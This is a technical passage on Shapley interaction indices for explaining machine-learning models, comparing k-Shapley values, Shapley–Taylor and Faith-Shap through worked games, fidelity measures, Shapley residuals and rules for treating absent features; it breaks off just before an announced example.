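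For the four-feature game at k = 2, the fit is short enough to do by hand. With a for each feature and b for each pair, the explanation predicts a for one feature, 2a + b for two, and 3a + 3b for three, and the true output is 0 each time. There are 4, 6 and 4 such coalitions, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1, so we minimise

4a² + 3(2a + b)² + 4(3a + 3b)², subject to 4a + 6b = 12

The solution is a = −2.4 and b = 3.6. The pair values must be large for the total to reach 12, and the negative single-feature values offset them in the smaller coalitions, where the output is 0.

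The weights follow from the axioms. Tsai and colleagues prove that every fit of this type satisfies linearity, that symmetry holds exactly when the weights depend only on the coalition's size, and that interaction efficiency holds exactly when the fit is required to be perfect on the empty and full coalitions. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only the Shapley weights. Faith-Shap is therefore unique, but only among least-squares fits that give finite weight to every coalition between the empty and the full one. The Shapley–Taylor index also satisfies the four axioms, but it is not such a fit.

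In terms of Möbius interactions, Faith-Shap adds to m(S) a share of every interaction T that contains S and has more than k features. With s = |S| and t = |T|, Enouen and Liu simplify the share to

(−1)^(k−s) · C(k + s − 1, s − 1) · C(t − s − 1, k − s) / C(t + k − 1, k)

None of these factors is zero, so each group's number includes a share of every interaction larger than k that contains the group. The sign of each factor depends only on k − s. Increasing k by one therefore flips the sign of a large interaction's share in every group that already had a number, as long as the interaction is still larger than the new k.

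Faith-Banzhaf is a related index that gives all coalitions the same weight, including the empty and the full one. *SPEX* (2025) likewise describes it as the unique solution of a regression. Like the Banzhaf value, it does not satisfy efficiency. At k = 2 in the four-feature game, it gives −3 to each feature, 3 to each pair and 2.25 to the empty group, so its fitted value for the full set is 8.25 instead of 12.

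### How much of a large interaction ends up where

The three efficient indices give the four-feature game these explanations:

| Index | Order k | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shapley values | 2 | −3 | 4 | – |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −2.4 | 3.6 | – |
| k-Shapley values | 3 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | 3 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 6 |

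Shapley–Taylor is the only index without spurious effects below the top order. Faith-Shap has the same kind of balancing terms as the k-Shapley values. At k = 3, it also assigns 0.6 to each single feature, whereas the k-Shapley values correctly assign 0.

The two differ more for larger interactions. Enouen and Liu tabulate the shares that each index assigns for interactions of up to 20 features. Multiplying their order-2 shares by the number of features and pairs gives the total that an interaction of size 1 contributes at each level:

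| Features in the interaction | k-Shapley: all features | k-Shapley: all pairs | Faith-Shap: all features | Faith-Shap: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | −4 | 5 | −1.45 | 2.45 |
| 20 | −9 | 10 | −1.71 | 2.71 |

For Shapley–Taylor, the totals are always 0 and 1. The k-Shapley totals grow without limit, while the Faith-Shap totals approach −2 and 3. Faith-Shap therefore also inflates the pair total, but never more than threefold. With three features, k-Shapley and Faith-Shap coincide, so at k = 2 they give the same result for any model without interactions among four or more features.

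### Eleven people on one task

Tsai and colleagues base much of their case against Shapley–Taylor on the 11-person game from the previous section, where a team of two or more produces 1 unit per person minus p per pair, and one person alone produces nothing. They expect a number near 1 for each person and a number near −p for each pair.

At k = 1, each person's Shapley value is 0.5 when p = 0.1. When p = 0.2 it is 0, because the losses among the 55 pairs cancel the full team's output. The table gives the values they report at k = 2 and the k-Shapley values, which they leave out but which follow from the SII.

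| Index | p = 0.1: each person | p = 0.1: each pair | p = 0.2: each person | p = 0.2: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| k-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

Faith-Shap comes very close to the expected values. For p = 0.1, the Shapley–Taylor values indicate that pairs help each other, and for p = 0.2 they are all zero, although every team of two to ten people produces something. In a symmetric game like this one, the order-2 Shapley–Taylor values depend only on the output with nobody, with one person and with everyone.

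Most of the table comes down to a single exception. If one person alone produced 1 unit instead of 0, the game would contain only individual effects of 1 and pair effects of −p, and all three efficient indices would report exactly that. The exception moves the pair number up by 0.2 in Shapley–Taylor, by 0.1 in the k-Shapley values, and by only 1/110, or about 0.009, in Faith-Shap. It also creates Möbius interactions of every size, from −3 for each triple and 4 for each group of four up to −11 for the whole team. (Tsai and colleagues count the game among those without interactions above pairs, which overlooks this.)

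The indices react so differently because they weight the contexts differently. A pair's number is an average of its discrete derivatives, and with 11 features the weights depend on how many others are present:

| Others present | Shapley–Taylor | SII and k-Shapley | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 10% | 4.5% |

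Changing the output of one person alone affects a pair's derivative only when zero or one others are present. Shapley–Taylor puts over a third of its weight on these cases, and Faith-Shap puts about an eighth. Tsai and colleagues describe the same pattern using the probability x from the Taylor series. Each index's value for a pair is an average over x of the expected derivative when each other feature is present with probability x. The SII weights all values of x equally. Shapley–Taylor weights them by 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to cases where few other features are present, and Faith-Shap weights them by 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to cases where about half are. In the four-feature game the expected derivative is 12x², so the average is 4 for the SII, 2 for Shapley–Taylor and 3.6 for Faith-Shap.

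Their second example also has a smooth rule with an exception for teams of one. Eleven family members can each run a wind turbine, and building costs per turbine fall as more of them join, which suggests positive interactions. But the family already owns one turbine, so a single member pays nothing. Faith-Shap gives each member 1.20 and each pair 0.07, Shapley–Taylor gives 3 and −0.29, and k-Shapley gives about 2.1 and −0.12. (The cost formula has a sign error where it enters the payoff, but the published values match the cost as described in the text.) The two games are therefore a single piece of evidence that Shapley–Taylor is fragile when small coalitions behave unlike the rest. This matters for real models because a coalition of one feature is an input in which every other feature has been removed or replaced.

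### Which index to prefer

A game that favours Shapley–Taylor is just as easy to find. In the three-feature majority game, where a single feature produces 0 and any two produce the full output of 1, Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3 at k = 2. Faith-Shap and the k-Shapley values both give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0. The best pairwise fit to this game has no pair terms, so a reader would conclude that the features act independently. The model with the extra c for three features also favours Shapley–Taylor, which gives the expected 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair.

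Recent papers have not settled which index to use. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, call Faith-Shap "the principled choice when explanation fidelity matters", because neither the SII nor Shapley–Taylor guarantees the best fit. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* builds on Shapley–Taylor, because at k = 2 it separates each feature's own effect from its interactions. The two arguments concern different goals. Someone who wants to predict the output for coalitions in general has a reason to use Faith-Shap, but finding out what a feature does by itself, starting from the baseline, requires a number that does not include parts of ten-way interactions.

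The argument from fidelity also depends on how coalitions are weighted. Faith-Shap has the smallest error under the Shapley weights, and Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest under equal weights. In the *shapiq* paper, Muschalik and colleagues note that the k-Shapley values are also optimal at k = 2, for slightly different weights. Someone who cares most about removing one or two features from the full input might want a different weighting. A claim that an index is "most faithful" therefore needs to specify the weights, and the axioms that single out the Shapley weights don't take into account which coalitions a user will ask about.

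The k-Shapley values are the hardest to justify as a division of the prediction, because their totals diverge most for large interactions. Their advantage is continuity with the SII. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* explains that game theorists never meant the SII to divide a payout. The players receive their Shapley values, and the interactions are additional information about who works well with whom. The k-Shapley values suit someone who reads the pair numbers as this kind of additional information. Muschalik and colleagues recommend them as "a good default choice" for their software, but warn that users can misinterpret interactions if they choose the wrong index for their purpose.

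Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That fits this dispute well, although the indices share four axioms and their remaining difference has a measurable cause. If a model has no interactions among more than k features, all three indices return the Möbius interactions. Computing two of them at order k is therefore a useful check, because if they disagree, the model must contain larger interactions. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the shares of several large interactions can cancel.

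## What accuracy means, and how it changes with the order

People usually accept a longer explanation because they expect it to be more accurate. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a page in the shapiq software's documentation, describes a trade-off in which a higher order gives more insight but leaves the reader with more numbers to interpret. Whether a higher order also improves accuracy depends on the definition of accuracy and on the index.

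### Faithfulness, predictive accuracy and estimation error

Papers on feature attribution use "accuracy" to mean three different things. Faithfulness is how closely the numbers in an explanation, summed within each coalition, match the game's value for that coalition. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's output matches real outcomes. Estimation error is the gap between the values a program returns and the exact values defined by the index.

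A model's predictive accuracy, an explanation's faithfulness to the model, and the precision of the estimated values can each be good while the others are bad. For example, a model that predicts badly can have a perfectly faithful explanation. Exact values require the output for all 2ⁿ coalitions, so most software works from a sample, which introduces estimation error. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators on 54 datasets by this kind of error. An estimator with no error would return the exact Shapley values at k = 1, but these might still describe the game poorly.

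Even the same statistic can measure different things. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* reports an R² for each order that is negative at order 1 and high at orders 2 and 3. This R² measures how closely the estimated interaction values match the true ones, rather than faithfulness. At order 1, the true Shapley values hardly varied, so even small errors were large in comparison.

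The explanation order most directly affects faithfulness. Because of interaction efficiency, the numbers already sum to the prediction at k = 1, so a higher order can improve accuracy only for coalitions in which some features are present and others absent. It may improve accuracy a lot for someone who wants to know what the model would do without a certain feature, but not for someone who only wants to see how the prediction adds up.

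### The Shapley-weighted error

The standard measure of faithfulness is the weighted sum of squared errors that Faith-Shap minimises. We can compute it for any index. Let ν̂ₖ(T) be the explanation's value for the coalition T, which is the sum of its numbers for all groups of up to k features inside T. Then

Error(k) = Σ μ(T) · [ν(T) − ν̂ₖ(T)]², with μ(T) = 1/C(n − 2, |T| − 1)

The sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, where efficient indices have no error. The size of this error depends on the units of the output, so researchers often convert it to an R²:

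R² = 1 − Error(k) / Σ μ(T) · [ν(T) − ν̄]²

Here ν̄ is the weighted average output of the game. An R² of 1 means that the explanation reproduces the game's output for every coalition. An R² of 0 means that it is no more accurate than predicting ν̄ every time, and a negative R² means that it is less accurate. The denominator includes the empty and full coalitions, so each needs a finite weight, which Muschalik and colleagues set to 1.

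In the four-feature game, the Shapley values predict 3, 6 and 9 for coalitions of one, two and three features, where the true output is 0. With the same weights and numbers of coalitions as in the Faith-Shap fit, the error at k = 1 is 4 · 3² + 6 · ½ · 6² + 4 · 9² = 468. The other rows follow in the same way from the values in the previous two sections:

| Order k | Index | One feature | Two features | Three features | Error | R² |
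|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | 3 | 6 | 9 | 468 | −2.52 |
| 2 | Faith-Shap | −2.4 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 79.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | k-Shapley values | −3 | −2 | 3 | 84 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 | 156 | −0.17 |
| 3 | Faith-Shap | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | k-Shapley values | 0 | −2 | 0 | 12 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 0.73 |
| 4 | all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

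At k = 1, the Shapley values fit this game worse than a constant guess would. They must sum to 12 for the full set, and with one number per feature, the predicted output rises by 3 each time a feature is added. The actual output stays at 0 until the last feature is added. Including pairwise terms removes most of the error, whichever index is used.

The indices also differ in which coalitions they get wrong. Shapley–Taylor is exact for every coalition with fewer than k features, because it assigns every group inside such a coalition its Möbius interaction. Its errors are all in larger coalitions. At k = 2, it predicts an output of 6 when one feature is missing, and its error there is twice that of the k-Shapley values. Shapley–Taylor therefore gives the exact effect of a single feature alone, but the other two indices are more accurate about what happens when one feature is removed.

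### When a higher order fits worse

Faith-Shap never fits worse at a higher order. An explanation of order 2 can copy any explanation of order 1 by giving every pair the number zero, so the best explanation of order 2 is at least as good as the best one of order 1. The same holds for every later step, because the weights stay the same and each set of possible explanations contains the previous one. But the fit doesn't always improve. In the three-feature majority game, Faith-Shap gives every pair zero at k = 2, so the error is the same as at k = 1.

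The other two indices come with no such guarantee, since neither minimises this error. The 11-person game from the previous section, in which one person alone produces nothing, shows how badly this can turn out. With a loss of p = 0.1 per pair, the errors are:

| Order k | Faith-Shap | k-Shapley values | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 60.5 | 231 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 218 | 4,369 |

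Going from single features to pairs removes five-sixths of the error with Faith-Shap, leaves it unchanged with the k-Shapley values and almost quadruples it with Shapley–Taylor. At k = 3, only Faith-Shap has a lower error than the Shapley values. The other two indices have much higher errors, even though their explanations are longer. All three errors are zero at k = 11.

Shapley–Taylor fails here the way a Taylor series can. At k = 3 it is exact for teams of one and two, which produce 0 and 1.9, but it extends the steep rise between them to larger teams. It predicts that eight people produce 19.6, when they actually produce 5.2. Efficiency forces the prediction back to the true value only for the full team.

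The errors at k = 2 are the same for every value of p, because all three indices reproduce the pair effects of −p exactly and the whole error comes from the exception for people working alone. The error of the Shapley values does change with p, from 11 at p = 0 to 231 at p = 0.2. The k-Shapley values at order 2 have an error of 60.5, so they are much less accurate than the Shapley values in the first case and much more accurate in the second. A higher order helps when the model contains enough pair interaction that the Shapley values do not capture.

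### Why the k-Shapley values do not keep improving

The k-Shapley values are also a best fit, but to a standard that changes with the order. *KernelSHAP-IQ* builds them up in steps. It starts with the Shapley values, fits the SII of the pairs to the errors that the Shapley values leave, then fits the SII of the triples to the remaining errors, and so on. At step k, a coalition with between k and n − k features has the weight

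μₖ(T) = 1/C(n − 2k, |T| − k)

and all smaller and larger coalitions have a weight that approaches infinity. At k = 1, only the empty and the full coalition get this overwhelming weight, and the result is the Shapley values. At k = 2, coalitions with a single feature and coalitions that lack a single feature get it too.

In the four-feature game, the second step starts from Shapley values that are too high by 3, 6 and 9 for coalitions of one, two and three features. An SII of b for every pair lowers a coalition's fitted value by b/2 for each pair it splits. Coalitions of one or three features split three pairs and coalitions of two split four, so the fitted values fall by 1.5b, 2b and 1.5b. Under the new weights, only coalitions of one and three affect the fit. The best fit sets their shared correction, 1.5b, to the average of 3 and 9, which is 6, so b = 4, the SII. The Shapley weights also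 include coalitions of two, and the best b is then 3.6, the Faith-Shap value.

The 11-person game with p = 0.1 has the same structure. The Shapley values give each person 0.5, which is 0.5 too high for a person alone and 0.5 too low for a team of ten. Any number for the pairs would move both fitted values in the same direction by the same amount, so the best number is 0. The Shapley values are also too low for every team of two to nine people. A negative pair number would correct these errors, but the fit does not account for them.

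Changing the weights makes little difference in the four-feature game, where the errors at k = 2 are 84 and 79.2, but in the 11-person game one error is almost six times the other. The two weightings give similar results unless coalitions with only one feature present or only one missing behave differently from those in between.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* proves the result for k = 1 and k = 2. For higher orders, the result is a conjecture supported by numerical tests, and the least-squares fit covers only the coalitions with k to n − k features. The remaining coalitions enter through the SII's own weights. Even if the conjecture is true, each order is optimal only by its own standard, so the error under any fixed standard can rise from one order to the next.

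### Measurements on real models

The hand-made games were chosen to show what can happen, not what usually happens. To measure the latter, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) computed the Shapley-weighted R² at every order from 1 to n. They used synthetic games, each consisting of one interaction whose size they varied, and games from machine-learning applications. The application games came from a benchmark that includes predictions from census data with 14 features, house prices with 8 features, and images cut into up to 16 regions. For games of up to 16 players, they had computed the output for every coalition, as many as 65,536 per game, so sampling did not affect the results.

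R² generally rose with the order, and the largest gain came from adding pairs. Even the k-Shapley values improved strongly and consistently from k = 1 to k = 2, so the failure in the 11-person game does not seem typical of real models. Further increases in order were less dependable, and Muschalik and colleagues note that the k-Shapley values and Shapley–Taylor do not necessarily improve each time.

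The other exception was large interactions, which are fitted well only at a high order. For a game that consists of one interaction among all its features, R² at k = 1 is 0.33 with two features, −0.90 with three and −2.52 with four. In the same benchmark, games that explain single predictions had mostly smaller interactions than games in which the players are training examples and the output is the performance of a model trained on them. A good fit at k = 2 in one application is therefore weak evidence of a good fit in another.

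*HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same measure to hyperparameters, the settings one chooses before training a model, such as the learning rate. In its main game, the value of a coalition is the best performance one can reach by tuning only the hyperparameters in it and leaving the others at their defaults. R² was close to 1 at order 3, so larger interactions added little. The paper's benchmarks have four to ten hyperparameters. The close fit is much more informative with ten, where an explanation of order 3 has 175 numbers instead of 1,023, than with four, where it leaves out only one of the 15 possible groups.

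The fit can be good even though the same games had many higher-order Möbius interactions, because large interactions with opposite signs can offset each other within most coalitions. The 11-person game also has large interactions among groups of every size, yet Faith-Shap reaches an R² of 0.96 with pairs alone. The number of interactions an explanation omits is therefore a poor measure of its faithfulness.

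The most detailed recent figures come from language models. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) studied features inside the models instead of input features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed various subsets of them, and measured how the language model's behaviour changed. They sampled 384 subsets and used 256 to fit two models of these changes, one with single features and one with pairs. They tested both on the other 128.

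They did this for three language models and six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Predictions from single features already ranked the unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9782 with measured behaviour. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.9959, and the correlation improved in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The gain was much larger in a harder test, where they combined features to steer a model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and the rank correlation rose from 0.5874 to 0.7790. Their measure of ordering errors, which gives more weight to a reversal when the two subsets differ more, fell from 0.1444 to 0.0606.

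These results agree with the 2024 experiment on the value of pairs, but that experiment's R² values are not comparable with Shapley-weighted ones. Ma and colleagues weight all subsets equally and do not require the fit to be exact for the full set. Under these conditions, the best fit to the four-feature game has an R² of 0.27 at k = 1, 0.67 at k = 2 and 0.93 at k = 3. The Shapley values, which must match the full output, had an R² of −2.52 for the same game. Interpreting an explanation's R² therefore requires knowing the weights and whether the explanation has to sum to the prediction.

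With equal weights, however, each order adds a fixed amount to R², regardless of the highest order included. For pairs, this amount is the sum of the squared average derivatives, divided by 16 times the variance of the output. In the four-feature game, the average derivative of a pair over its four contexts is 3 and the variance is 8.4375, so the six pairs add 6 · 9/(16 · 8.4375) = 0.4. Ma and colleagues also prove that their ordering error never exceeds the share of variance that the best fit leaves unexplained. A faithful explanation is therefore safe to use for choosing between coalitions, but an explanation can rank coalitions well and still get their outputs wrong.

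In practice, the measured fit at a higher order also includes estimation error. With 16 features, a model with pairs has 137 coefficients, counting the constant, and 256 subsets can determine them. A full model of order 3 has 697 coefficients, too many for 256 subsets to determine. It could have a larger error on new subsets than the pair model, even though the best possible fit at order 3 is at least as good.

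### Shapley residuals: which features order 1 misses

R² is a single number for the whole game, so it cannot show which features the Shapley values misrepresent. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure for each feature. It represents the coalitions as the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature, and the change in output along the edge is that feature's marginal contribution.

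To compute the Shapley residual of feature i, we assign its marginal contributions to the edges where i joins a coalition, and 0 to all other edges. We then find the game νᵢ whose changes along the edges have the smallest sum of squared differences from these numbers. The value νᵢ(N) is the Shapley value of i, and the differences that remain on the edges form the residual. The residual is zero only if i adds the same amount to every coalition, because the assigned numbers are then exactly the changes in a game where only i matters. Otherwise, no game has exactly these changes.

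The two games from the first section have the same Shapley values but different residuals. In the additive model, where each feature always adds 3, all residuals are zero. In the four-feature game, each feature's residual is 73% as long as its list of marginal contributions, where length means the square root of the sum of squares.

A group of inputs also has a residual, which is the sum of its members' residuals. Kumar and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each input is 1 and averages 0 when absent. All three Shapley values are 1, but the residual is zero for x₁ and nonzero for x₂ and x₃, so x₂ and x₃ take part in interactions. Their residual as a group is zero, so they interact only with each other.

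A test on real data used a decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether someone is in an office. Its predictive accuracy was excellent, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, where 1 is perfect. In one case, knowing only the light level raised the tree's average output from 0.24 to 0.40, knowing only the hour raised it to 0.25, and knowing both lowered it to 0.01. The light level thus adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when it is known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which makes the light level look unimportant, but the large residual shows that it matters.

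An explanation of order 2 is more specific than this warning. It gives 0.16 for the light, 0.01 for the hour and −0.40 for the pair, so the reader sees both the effect and the combination that reverses it. However, it can miss or misplace larger interactions, whereas the residuals reflect interactions of every size. The residuals are therefore useful for deciding whether to go beyond order 1. Computing them exactly requires the output for every coalition, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 features. They did not test whether seeing the residuals improves people's decisions.

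## When a low order is exact: additive models and the treatment of absent features

For some models, a low-order explanation has no error on any coalition. The Shapley values are already exact for the additive model from the first section, where each feature adds 3 regardless of which others are present. Whether a low order is exact depends on the model's structure and on how the analyst fills in absent features.

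### Models and games without large interactions

A generalized additive model (GAM) of order k is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k features:

f(x) = Σ fₛ(xₛ), summed over all groups S of at most k features

Here xₛ stands for the values of the features in S, and the empty group contributes a constant. A GAM of order 1 is a sum of curves of any shape, one per feature. Order 2 adds a surface for each pair, which an analyst can still plot as a heat map. Every function of n features is a GAM of order n, so the definition restricts a model only when k is smaller than n.

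From order 2 on, the same model can be split into terms in more than one way. For example, x₁x₂ has no single-feature effects, but it equals (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has two.

The matching idea in game theory is the k-additive game, which Grabisch introduced in 1997. Its Möbius interactions are zero for every group of more than k features. In a 1-additive game, a coalition is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) gives weighted graph games as an example of order 2. The players are the points of a network, and a coalition is worth the total weight of the links inside it. According to *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026), the number of coefficients needed to describe a k-additive game with n players grows only as nᵏ for a fixed k. With 20 players, a 2-additive game has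 210 coefficients, while an unrestricted game has about a million.

An explanation of order k is always exact for a k-additive game, because the k-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap then all return the Möbius interactions. But a game describes one prediction of a model under one rule for absent features, and not every rule turns a GAM of order k into a k-additive game.

### Three rules for absent features

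Suppose a model has two features and only feature 1 is present. There are three common ways to compute the game's value:

- **Baseline:** f(x₁, b₂), where b₂ is a fixed reference value.
- **Interventional (or marginal):** the average of f(x₁, X₂) over the values X₂ that feature 2 takes in the whole dataset, regardless of x₁.
- **Conditional (or observational):** the average of f(x₁, X₂) over only those cases in which feature 1 has the value x₁.

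If a borrower has a high income and the debt feature is absent, the interventional rule fills in debts from borrowers in general, while the conditional rule fills in debts from borrowers with that income.

Bordt and von Luxburg show that each of these rules also splits the model into components. Their result requires that the game's value is f(x) when all features are present, and that a coalition's value depends only on the values of the features in it. Blurring a region of an image to remove it would violate the second condition, because the result still depends on that region's pixels. When both conditions hold, the Möbius interaction of a group S depends only on the features in S, since its formula uses only coalitions inside S. The Möbius interactions also sum to the prediction, so computing them for every input gives component functions that add up to the model.

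Any decomposition of f into a sum of components also defines a value function, in which a coalition's value is the sum of all components that use only its features. The Möbius interactions of this value function are the original components. Each decomposition therefore corresponds to exactly one value function, so choosing how to treat absent features amounts to choosing how to split the model into terms.

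The explanation of the model x₁x₂ depends on the baseline values that replace absent features. At the input (3, 4) with a baseline of 0 for both features, the single features get 0 and the pair gets 12, so the Shapley values are 6 and 6. With a baseline of 1 for both, the components are x₁ − 1 = 2, x₂ − 1 = 3 and (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 6, plus a constant of 1, and the Shapley values are 5 and 6.

### The recovery theorem

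Bordt and von Luxburg's main result states when a low order is enough. Suppose f is a GAM of order k, and one of these two conditions holds:

- The analyst uses the interventional rule. The features may then be correlated in any way.
- The analyst uses the conditional rule, and the features are statistically independent.

Then the k-Shapley values and the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices of order k are equal, and they recover the components of f. In particular, ordinary Shapley values recover any GAM of order 1, however nonlinear its component functions are.

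We only need to show that every group S of more than k features has a Möbius interaction m(S) of zero. Take one term of the model, which depends on a group T of at most k features. S is larger than T, so it contains some feature i outside T. m(S) is an alternating sum over the coalitions inside S, and we can pair the coalitions that differ only in whether they include i. The two members of each pair have opposite signs. The term does not depend on i, so under the interventional rule its average is the same for both, and they cancel. The same argument works for a fixed baseline. Under the conditional rule, knowing feature i can change what we expect of the features in T, so the pairs cancel only if the features are independent.

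The theorem guarantees components of the right order, but they may differ from the terms the modeller wrote, as with x₁x₂ and the baseline of 1. The recovered numbers are also easy to misread as slopes. Enouen and Liu use the model cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the Shapley value of feature 1 is zero, although the output changes steeply with x₁ there. The Shapley value gives only the height of the feature's curve at that point, with no information about nearby inputs.

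Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result with standard software. They trained a GAM of order 1 to predict whether Californians commute for more than 20 minutes, and ran Kernel SHAP, which estimates interventional Shapley values. For the feature that encodes where a person works, the model's curve is a step function. The estimates lay almost exactly on it, including at the jumps, where a local linear approximation would fail.

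### How correlation turns an additive model into an interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg also give an example that shows why the conditional rule needs independence. The model is f = x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. The two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, so if we know x₁, we expect feature 2 to be ρx₁. The conditional game is

ν(∅) = 0, ν({1}) = (1 + ρ)x₁, ν({2}) = (1 + ρ)x₂, ν({1, 2}) = x₁ + x₂

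and the Möbius interaction of the pair is

m({1, 2}) = x₁ + x₂ − (1 + ρ)x₁ − (1 + ρ)x₂ = −ρ(x₁ + x₂)

For ρ = 0.5 and the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, the prediction is 2. Under the interventional rule, the Shapley values are 2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, which match the model's terms. Under the conditional rule, feature 1 alone has a value of 3, feature 2 alone has a value of 0, and the pair has an interaction of −1, so the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5.

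Feature 2 has its average value here and adds nothing to the sum, but it receives −0.5 because the attribution measures how learning its value changes the expected prediction. Someone who knows that x₁ = 2 expects x₂ = 1 and a prediction of 3, so learning that x₂ is actually 0 lowers the prediction to 2, a change of −1. If they learn x₂ first, the expected prediction stays at 0. The average of these two changes, −1 and 0, is −0.5.

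The pair's interaction here comes entirely from the data. Each feature carries some information about the other, so the negative value corrects for counting that information twice. Enouen and Liu separate such redundant interactions from synergistic ones by the covariance between the interaction and the prediction across the data. This covariance is negative for redundant interactions and equals −1.5 here. They stress that neither Shapley values nor Faith-Shap can distinguish the two kinds. A reader of a conditional explanation at k = 2 may therefore see a large pair value even though the model treats the two features separately.

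Under the interventional rule, explanations become exact for all inputs when their order reaches the order of the model. Under the conditional rule, Enouen and Liu prove that if no group of more than k features ever has an interaction, the model is a GAM of order k. They also prove that the converse fails when features are correlated, since many GAMs of order k then have interactions among more than k features.

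### Comparing the rules with functional ANOVA

Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) is a statistical method that splits a function into a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair, and so on. The effect of a group is the average output when its features are fixed, minus the effects of all smaller groups inside it. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, point out that the same recursion defines the Möbius interactions. Each of the three rules therefore gives its own functional ANOVA, and one can compare the rules by comparing the effects they produce.

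The rules agree in some important cases. For a linear model, the interventional rule gives the same result as a baseline at the features' means. If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional rules agree. If, in addition, the model is linear in each feature separately, as x₁x₂ is, and the baseline is at the means, all three rules agree.

Fumagalli and colleagues also derive the effects for two normally distributed features, with and without a product term. With means of 0, variances of 1, a correlation of ρ and a baseline of 0, their formulas become:

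| Rule | Feature 1 in x₁ + x₂ | Pair in x₁ + x₂ | Feature 1 in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | Pair in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | x₁ | 0 | x₁ | x₁x₂ |
| Interventional | x₁ | 0 | x₁ − ρ | x₁x₂ + ρ |
| Conditional | (1 + ρ)x₁ | −ρ(x₁ + x₂) | (1 + ρ)x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ + ρ − ρ(x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂²) |

Correlation also slightly affects the interventional rule. When both features are absent, the rule draws them jointly from the data, where x₁x₂ averages ρ. When only one is absent, the product averages 0. This difference shifts the effects by a constant but creates no interaction that the model lacks. The conditional rule changes the shape of the effects. In the second model, it gives feature 1 a squared term that is not in f.

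They then tested the rules on a model with four features, in which the fourth does nothing:

F = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

They explained the prediction for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.9, the conditional rule gave all four features about the same large effect when each was the only one present (the formula gives 6.5 for each of the first three and 6.4 for the fourth). When the other three features were already present, each feature added almost nothing, because its value could already be predicted from theirs.

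The fourth feature has an effect of exactly 0 under the baseline and interventional rules. Its conditional effect is nonzero because knowing x₄ changes the conditional game. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the game rather than the model. But an auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, could draw the wrong conclusion from a nonzero conditional value.

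### Inputs that never occur

The interventional rule has a serious weakness, although these results seem to favour it. It fills in a case's absent features with values from other cases, and the resulting combination may be impossible. In a forest dataset that Enouen and Liu use, alpine soils occur only at high altitudes, but drawing the altitude from the whole dataset can pair alpine soil with a low one. The model still returns a number for this input, and the explanation has to fit it. An explanation that fits the game perfectly may therefore describe how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

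An extreme case shows how far this can go. Suppose x₁ = x₂ in every real case and both average 0. The three models below then make identical predictions on all real data. At the input (3, 3), they all predict 6, but with a baseline of 0 their Möbius interactions are very different:

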